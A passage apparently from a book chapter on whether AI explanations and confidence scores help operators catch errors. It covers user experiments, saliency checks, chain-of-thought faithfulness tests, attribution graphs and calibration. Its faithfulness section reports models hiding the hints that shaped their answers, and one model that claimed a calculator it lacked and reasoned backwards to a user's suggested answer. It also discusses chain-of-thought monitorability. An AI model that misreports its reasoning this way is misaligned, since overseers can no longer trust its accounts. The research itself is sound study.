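Much of the early evidence for explanations came from studies in which the AI would have done better without the person. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight studies in which people made decisions with an AI that explained itself, and found this in all eight. In one of them, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The explanations might have helped people judge the reviews, or might just have persuaded them to defer to the AI.

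*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a different kind of transparency, in which people see the whole model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw the formula while others saw only its predictions. All four versions made the same predictions, so any difference in the results had to come from the presentation.

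People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its price far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Anyone who read the formula could have found the cause of the mistake, but the extra numbers seem to have distracted people from how odd the apartment was. When people also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

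Confidence scores did better than explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Seventy-two people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the AI's confidence appropriately followed it more when its confidence was high. But their decisions were no more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. The pilot in the earlier icing example gained from seeing the aid's confidence because she judged ambiguous cases better than the aid did, an advantage these participants lacked. Explanations did not affect when people followed the AI, but this is weak evidence because only nine people saw them.

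Bansal and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that people would gain little by blindly following it. The 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent.

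The overall figure combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen with the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Using better explanations, with highlights chosen by a person instead of the AI, did not significantly improve accuracy.

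The explanations for the admission questions were short written arguments, like those language models now produce. The researchers wrote one for the AI's choice whether that choice was right or wrong. A language model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer, so an operator has little protection against errors if they judge its answers by how reasonable the arguments sound.

### What the meta-analyses say

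Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. They suggested that the field focus less on both and more on who does which part of the task.

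Newer results are slightly more favorable to explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people who got AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only a little. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

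In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, here by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, here by 0.35. This time, however, people gained more from AI in experiments where it provided an explanation.

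That apparent reversal is not strong evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The gain is measured against people working alone, so it would also appear if explanations only made people follow a good AI more often. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the 2026 analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks.

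Haag's comparison with AI advice alone is closer to the choice a designer faces, because operators who could get an explanation usually have the AI's output already. In that comparison, explanations help a little on average, but this average could combine a benefit when the AI is right with harm when it is wrong.

### Explanations that expose a mistake

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when they make its mistakes easy to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check.

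Researchers asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI, which named one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the line.

The highlighted route did not change over-reliance on small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance on the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, because the maze was hard to solve but the line was still easy to follow. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones.

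The researchers designed the maze experiment so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Explanations in real use don't guarantee this. If a system mistakes haze for a boat, highlighting the haze does not reveal the mistake, and an explanation may not match what the model did. The maze result therefore suggests that an explanation is useful only if the operator can check it against something outside the model with less effort than doing the whole task herself.

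On the ferry, "boat-like shape in the upper left of the image" does not meet this condition. "Possible boat, 20 degrees left of the bow, 900 metres away" is more useful because the officer can look there with binoculars or check the radar, and so find out if the model is wrong. This message doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, and many researchers would hardly call it an explanation.

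### Making people decide first

Another approach changes when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In one, they decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they had to click to see it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The figures below are for picking the ingredient.

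| | No AI | AI answer and explanation at once | AI answer and explanation after a thinking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer and explanation immediately were right only 8 per cent of the time, while people without any AI were right about half the time. The thinking step made up nearly half of that difference, which is a large improvement for an operator whose main job is to catch failures.

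Overall accuracy rose by only one point, though. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, so improving from 8 to 27 per cent on those should have added almost five points. The gap suggests that the thinking step also led people to reject more good advice. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the ferry, wrongly rejecting a "boat" label could cause a collision, which is worse than the unnecessary detour that follows from accepting a false one, unless the detour leads towards a sandbank.

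People also found these interfaces more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface from user ratings would probably pick one that let more errors through. These interfaces mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In Cau and Spano (2025), by contrast, explaining the AI's prediction when it was wrong and unsure reduced over-reliance among people low in need for cognition but increased it among people high in it. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking are good at finding sense in a bad explanation. These two results make it hard to recommend a single design for everyone.

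Other tests of delayed advice have had mixed results. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula were better at correcting its mistakes if they had first made their own estimates. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, which tested advice on request and advice shown only when the AI disagreed, found no significant improvement in overall performance. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically. This is understandable, because people ask when they are unsure, which also makes it harder for them to judge the answer.

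Operators also need time to decide before they see the model's output. The detour came fifteen minutes before the alarm, so the ferry officer would have had time to record what she saw in the haze before the model showed its label, but the two minutes after the autopilot disconnected would have been too short.

### From online tasks to trained operators

Most of these experiments were short and had little at stake. The meal study took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. In a set of 74 studies of people working with AI, the typical participant completed one session with no practice trials and made about 30 decisions, usually without being told whether each one was right. Operators, by contrast, have months of training and may have to answer for a mistake in court.

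Of the groups with much recent evidence, clinicians are the most similar to trained operators, and they also follow bad advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, more than 200 dermatologists classified 24 cases each, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point overall, with a rise of 3 points when the advice was right and a fall of 7 when it was wrong, even though they had already made their own decision on each case.

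*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a wider gap. Clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it suggested a wrong one. Some of that difference may arise because the children the software misdiagnoses are also harder for people to diagnose.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, describes a more encouraging study, which deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short, as it usually is for an operator taking over from failing automation.

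Whether a trained operator would do better than an online volunteer probably depends on how her skill compares with the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that when people alone did better than the AI, the two together did better than either, but when the AI alone did better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. In one experiment they cite, which used the same design for three tasks, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. An experienced officer looking for boats may be more like the people identifying birds. As models improve, she will become more like the people checking reviews, who did worse with the AI's help than the AI did alone. Bainbridge made a similar point about computers that make better decisions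 than the people checking them.

Money and expertise are reasons to expect less over-reliance at work than online. However, the AI in the explanation experiments was typically wrong in 15 to 35 per cent of cases. Real failures are rarer, which is a reason to expect more over-reliance at work and also limits the simulator experiments. The explanation experiments also present one case at a time and ask for a decision, whereas an officer on a quiet night must first notice that a decision is needed.

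### Should designers test the system instead of explaining it?

Some researchers conclude that operators need proof that a system works more than they need explanations of its outputs. Alex John London argued this for medicine in 2019, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar view in 2021. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could observe that it did. On this view, a hospital should ask how often a diagnostic system was right on patients like its own, and a fluent explanation of each diagnosis is at best a distraction.

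The experiments support part of this argument. If explanations make people accept more wrong answers, adding them to a poorly tested system could make it more dangerous, and no explanation can make up for a high error rate.

But an operator cannot tell from an overall test result whether the case in front of her is an exception, as in the icing aid example. Zhang and colleagues note that showing people an AI's high overall accuracy makes them trust it more, but may not help them judge which answers to trust.

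Better testing can help operators judge when to doubt a model's output. Suppose a ferry's image model mislabels 200 of 10,000 test images: 50 of the 9,000 clear ones and 150 of the 1,000 hazy ones. Its error rate is 2 per cent overall, but about 0.6 per cent in clear weather and 15 per cent in haze. An officer who knows the rate for each condition has good reason to doubt a label on a hazy night. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, recommends giving clinicians this sort of information, including a system's intended use, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence. This only works for conditions that someone thought to test, so the figures for haze won't help if there is salt on the lens and nobody tested for that.

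The evidence that operators can learn the remaining exceptions from experience is not encouraging. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gave physicians an AI's classification of each patient and then showed them the patient's outcome. The physicians struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Nobody had told them whether the system had passed any tests, and the researchers think they probably assumed it had. If so, a "validated" label could make it harder for operators to notice failures that the validation missed.

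How much explanation to require may also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review in which an accurate but opaque system is acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk treatment requires detailed justification. This is sensible if the person has the time and means to check the justification. Otherwise, the requirement gives people the most persuasive text in the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm. A designer who wants to use explanations in high-risk work should first test them on cases where the AI is wrong, with the people who will use them.

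## Tests of whether an explanation matches what the model did

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what determined the model's output. Experiments with users can show whether an explanation improves their decisions, but not whether it is faithful. An unfaithful explanation does not help a developer or investigator find the cause of an error, even if it improved users' decisions in a trial.

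### Why developers can't simply look inside

The people who train a model can read every number inside it and rerun it as often as they like, which is far more access than investigators had to Air France 447. This access helps less than it should because nobody gave those numbers a meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares this kind of research to biology because training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces very complicated mechanisms.

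Studying a model's neurons, its small computing units, one at a time can be uninformative, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. If one neuron in the ferry's image model responded to masts, wet glass and the letter H, a developer who saw it become active would learn very little.

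Explanations of a model's output come either from a second program or from text that the model writes about itself. People judge these explanations by what they know about the task. A heatmap that highlights a boat-shaped patch of haze looks right because a person would have looked there too, but that is not evidence of what the model did. To test an explanation, someone has to change the input or the model and check whether the effect matches what the explanation implies.

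### Scoring the importance of each input

The simplest explanation of this kind comes from removing parts of the input one at a time:

importance of a part = score with the whole input − score with that part removed

Suppose the ferry's model gives a hazy image a score of 0.80 for "boat", and a developer covers parts of the image in turn.

| Part covered | Score for "boat" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
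| Bright patch in the haze | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Horizon | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Time printed in the corner | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The printed time should not matter. Perhaps one camera that printed the time filmed most of the boats in the training video. The developer has found a fault that would be hard to spot from the labels alone.

Removing parts of an image can also give misleading results. If either of two bright patches is enough for "boat", covering one leaves the score at 0.80, so the test gives each patch an importance of zero, even though covering both would lower the score. Testing every combination of parts would reveal this, but takes over a million runs for 20 parts. A grey rectangle over part of the sea also makes the image unlike anything in the training video, so the score may fall because of the rectangle rather than because the sea is hidden.

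A faster method calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Developers display the result as a heatmap, or saliency map, and many variants produce cleaner pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of these maps that work even when nobody knows what the correct map is.

The first test replaced the model's trained values with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. The randomised model has lost what it learned about birds, so a map that explained how the model recognised a bird should change. The second test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This model did no better than chance on images it had not seen, so its maps should look different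 from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, a method that draws a coarser map from one of the last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed when the model's values became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model. Such a map of a bird looks convincing because birds have clear outlines.

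Some methods gave a mixed result, and a small example shows why. Take a model with two inputs:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient gives the importances *w*₁ and *w*₂, which depend only on what the model learned. A popular variant multiplies each gradient by its input, giving *w*₁*x*₁ and *w*₂*x*₂. If the second pixel is black, *x*₂ is 0, so its importance is 0 whatever the value of *w*₂. For a white digit on a black background, the map therefore traces the digit even when the model's values are random. In the experiments, the outline stayed visible while the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that numerical comparisons sometimes distinguished maps that looked the same to the eye, but an operator can only judge the maps by eye.

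*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated the 2018 results by finding that the outcome of the test depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted that object and passed. The original test therefore gives little reason to prefer one method to the other.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation matches what the model did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that turned the model's internal values into random blotches would pass, because the blotches would change whenever the values did. The images with several objects make a better test because the researchers know which object the map should highlight, though nobody knows this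 on a hazy night at sea.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Language models can give reasons for their answers, and many now write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so this text can affect the answer. But the model also does a lot of computation that it doesn't write down, so the text may leave out whatever determined the answer.

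Researchers plant a hint to test whether a model's explanation matches what the model did. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. They ask it again with one addition, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different. They then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint or gives only other reasons for C.

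acknowledgement rate = changed answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that models changed their answers in response to suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options, but never mentioned these influences in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic's "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" tested newer models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated that study on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

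| Model | Study | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |

The models Young tested answered 498 questions, and hints changed 10,276 answers, just over a quarter of those given with a hint. How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints that worked through consistency and 53.9 per cent of those that appealed to someone's opinion. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgement rate better than model size did.

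The increase from 25 to 90 per cent in the table does not establish progress, because the studies tested different models and the rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model can mention the professor without indicating that it followed him. When Young applied three methods of judging this to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

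Operators may have more reason to worry about the gap between the chain of thought and the final answer. In a keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

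Young reports that unfaithful chains of thought in the Anthropic study were also longer than faithful ones, so an explanation that looks thorough deserves no extra trust. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An operator would want to know that a correct answer had relied on a hint, because the next hint may be wrong.

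A hint test can only detect influences that the tester planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. One sign is a model contradicting itself. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different plausible argument each time. Models that produce a long chain of thought were more faithful, but not entirely.

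### A useful record that may not last

Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. For monitoring, the text only needs to correlate with dangerous behaviour, not describe every influence on an answer. Hint tests can also understate how much a chain of thought reveals, because a model can follow a simple hint without reasoning. It is more likely to write out its reasoning when a task has many steps.

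Also in 2025, Tomek Korbak and many co-authors described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The group included several OpenAI researchers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The opportunity exists because current models do much of their hard reasoning in ordinary language. It is fragile because nobody designed them to keep doing so, and changes in training or design could make the text less informative. The group wanted developers to measure how well they can monitor each model and consider the result when deciding how to train and release it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

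It is reasonable to use chains of thought as evidence, provided that people treat them as accounts that may be incomplete or false. A passage that describes a plan to break a rule deserves attention, but the absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that no plan exists.

### Tracing the computation

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to show the steps that a model takes but does not write down. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

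They first train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. The training penalises having many features active at once, which pushes each one towards a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million features. They then take one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

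contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

A graph of all these contributions can have millions of connections, so a program removes the unimportant ones. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many features and other points, and explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of points often remain. Researchers label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

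Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. The graph showed both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct one.

The graph is still only a hypothesis. It describes the substitute features, with corrections that make their output match the original model's on that prompt, and two systems can produce the same output on one input through different computations. The researchers therefore intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the step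 through Texas, because the replacement would not be expected to change the answer that way if the model used only the shortcut.

The same method can check a chain of thought. When asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the prompt also included an answer that the user claimed to have worked out, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate result that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. But for the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the graph, and the model kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for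 selected sentences of a chain of thought to look for mismatches between the written reasoning and the model's computation.

Most of the computation is still unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their method does not explain why the model attends to particular parts of the text, so it could not show why the model picked up the user's suggestion. Each graph also contains error terms that nobody can interpret. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using this method would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

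Other groups can now check this work. Anthropic released software for tracing open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the idea to an image-generating model. It switches off single features in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions, because an internally consistent graph can still make wrong predictions about the original model. Its 86 test cases came from its own case studies, so they are not an independent sample.

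### Reading words from the middle of a model

Attribution graphs are slow to build and read. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a quicker method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, at any point in its processing. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is

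word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position in the text. *J* is the average effect of a small change in those numbers on the final layer, measured over a thousand prompts. *W* is the table the model uses to turn the final layer into a score for every word. Developers calculate *J* once for each layer, and after that each reading takes little computation.

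For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction in the model's activations with the ant direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports an outside reproduction of a small example on an open model.

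Another experiment shows why the swap is necessary. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked which language the passage was in, or who had written famous books in that language. When the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the swap. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the output, so a lens reading needs an intervention before it can count as an explanation.

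The lens can describe at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but this part affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of an unstated step into the small part that the lens can describe and the rest. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent. However, the lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single word or word fragment, some readings make no sense, and well-practised behaviour can bypass this part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring this part is enough to catch a dangerous plan.

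One result supports METR's view of written reasoning. Suppressing the contents of the lens hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think writing replaces some of what the model would otherwise hold internally. If so, a chain of thought is most informative on problems that are too long for the model to solve without one.

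### Building models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use inherently interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow. An explanation that always agreed with an opaque model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases misleads its users in the other 10 per cent, and they don't know which cases those are.

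Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate than opaque ones. When the data is a table of meaningful quantities, they are often just as accurate. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

Her critics reply that language and images are different. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and no model that people can follow from start to finish matches large networks on open-ended language or vision. The gap depends heavily on the task and can be small on a narrow one. A bird-recognition network that Rudin's group published in 2019 lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. It compares parts of a photograph with stored examples, but still relies on an ordinary opaque network to judge the resemblance.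 *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a newer image model designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model's values.

For language, the attribution work offers a rough indication. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a small language model with more readable features, without prompt-specific corrections, the resulting model chose the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They left out the easiest prompts, which lowers the figure. They also kept the original attention layers, which are not interpretable. The features were trained to imitate an existing model, so a readable model trained from scratch might do better or worse.

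Much safety-critical automation works with measured quantities, and Rudin's argument is hard to refute in those cases. A few readable rules about rudder angle and engine power, without a neural network, could have warned the ferry officer that something was wrong, but they could not have shown whether there was a boat in the haze. People can also read a model and still miss its mistakes, as those who could see the apartment-price formula did.

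### What is usable in two minutes

Most of these methods are too slow for the person at the controls. The ferry officer has two minutes, and reading 500 words of reasoning at 250 words a minute would use all of it. Even when an attribution graph is useful, an expert usually needs one to two hours to understand it. A heatmap can appear quickly, but the officer cannot test it and could not tell a faithful one from the output of an edge detector.

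An operator with only seconds to act can use only information whose reliability someone has already established, such as a rudder angle or a simple rule shown with the readings that triggered it. The Jacobian lens might one day provide a warning of this kind to people who supervise AI agents. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, it showed that a model had internally flagged suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it hostile instructions. A single word from the lens is quick to read, but as with the changing labels in Tempe, someone would first have to count how often it appears when nothing is wrong.

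An investigator has time to change a model's input and run it again. After the grounding, she could rerun the image model on the stored frame with the bright patch covered, then the printed time, then both, to see which change removes the "boat". With a language model, she could delete a suspicious sentence from the prompt and check whether the model still takes the same action, which is the hint test in reverse. The BEA's simulation of Air France 447 worked on the same principle.

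Testing an explanation by rerunning the model requires the exact input, the same model version and the same settings. Tests that suppress a feature inside the model also require its internal values, which only the developer has for most commercial systems. An investigator cannot test the explanation if the log holds only the model's answer and its stated reasons.

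## Measurements of whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does

An operator who has no time to test a model's explanation may still have time to read a confidence score. If the ferry's image model had labelled the patch of haze "boat, 55 per cent", the officer would have had a reason to check before accepting the new track. Confidence scores are also easier to test than explanations, because a developer needs only the model's outputs, its confidence in each one, and the right answers, and doesn't have to look inside the model.

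### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if its outputs are right as often as its confidence implies. Of 100 labels with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct. To check this, developers sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

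ECE = sum over all bins of (outputs in the bin ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the image model labels 1,000 images taken in ordinary weather and another 1,000 taken in haze, and its accuracy differs between the two sets while its confidence stays the same.

| | 600 labels at 90% confidence | 400 labels at 60% confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 85% correct | 50% correct | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07 |
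| Haze | 70% correct | 40% correct | 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.20 |

The number of wrong labels rises from 290 to 420, but the officer sees no difference because on both days six labels in ten show 90 per cent confidence and the rest show 60. The ECE would reveal the problem, but only someone who already knows the right answers can calculate it.

A confidence figure with a low ECE may still not be useful. A model that was right 71 per cent of the time and attached "71 per cent" to every label would have an ECE of zero, but the officer could not use that figure to tell which labels were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, usually with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1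 is perfect separation. In the table, AUROC falls only from 0.70 to 0.65, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would miss most of the deterioration.

Overconfidence in neural networks became a prominent research topic with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Earlier research had found that small networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The larger network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for the smaller one.

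They suggested that a network becomes overconfident because it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident once it classifies almost all its training images correctly. During one stretch of training, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the network's probabilities got worse. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone may therefore choose an overconfident one.

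### Four methods and what they assume

Temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues recommended, adjusts the confidence of a finished model. The model gives each possible label a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = exp(its score ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ *T*) over all labels

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If "boat" scores 4 and "no boat" scores 0, the model's confidence is 98 per cent when *T* is 1 and 88 per cent when *T* is 2. The developer tries different values on labelled images that the model did not train on, and keeps the value that makes the probabilities fit the correct labels best. Changing *T* does not change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Adjusting this one number cut the large network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

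Temperature scaling relies on future images resembling the ones the developer used to choose *T*. If those images were mostly clear, the adjustment will be right for clear weather, but the formula will not lower confidence further in haze.

Another method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three models put the chance of a boat at 95, 90 and 25 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, and their disagreement is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. This group, called an ensemble, helps only if its members make different mistakes. Models that have all trained on the same haze-free video may all detect the same nonexistent boat. An ensemble of five also needs about five times the computation of a single model.

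A detector of unfamiliar inputs ignores the label and estimates whether the image resembles the training data. The developer might measure how far the model's internal numbers for an image are from those for the nearest training images, and set a threshold that only 1 in 100 familiar images exceeds. This assumes that the chosen measure captures the differences that cause errors. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained to estimate how probable an image is could fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. After training on photographs of animals and vehicles, the models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than those of animals and vehicles.

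Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the right one. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate *α*, such as 10 per cent.
2. For each of *n* labelled images that the model did not train on, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
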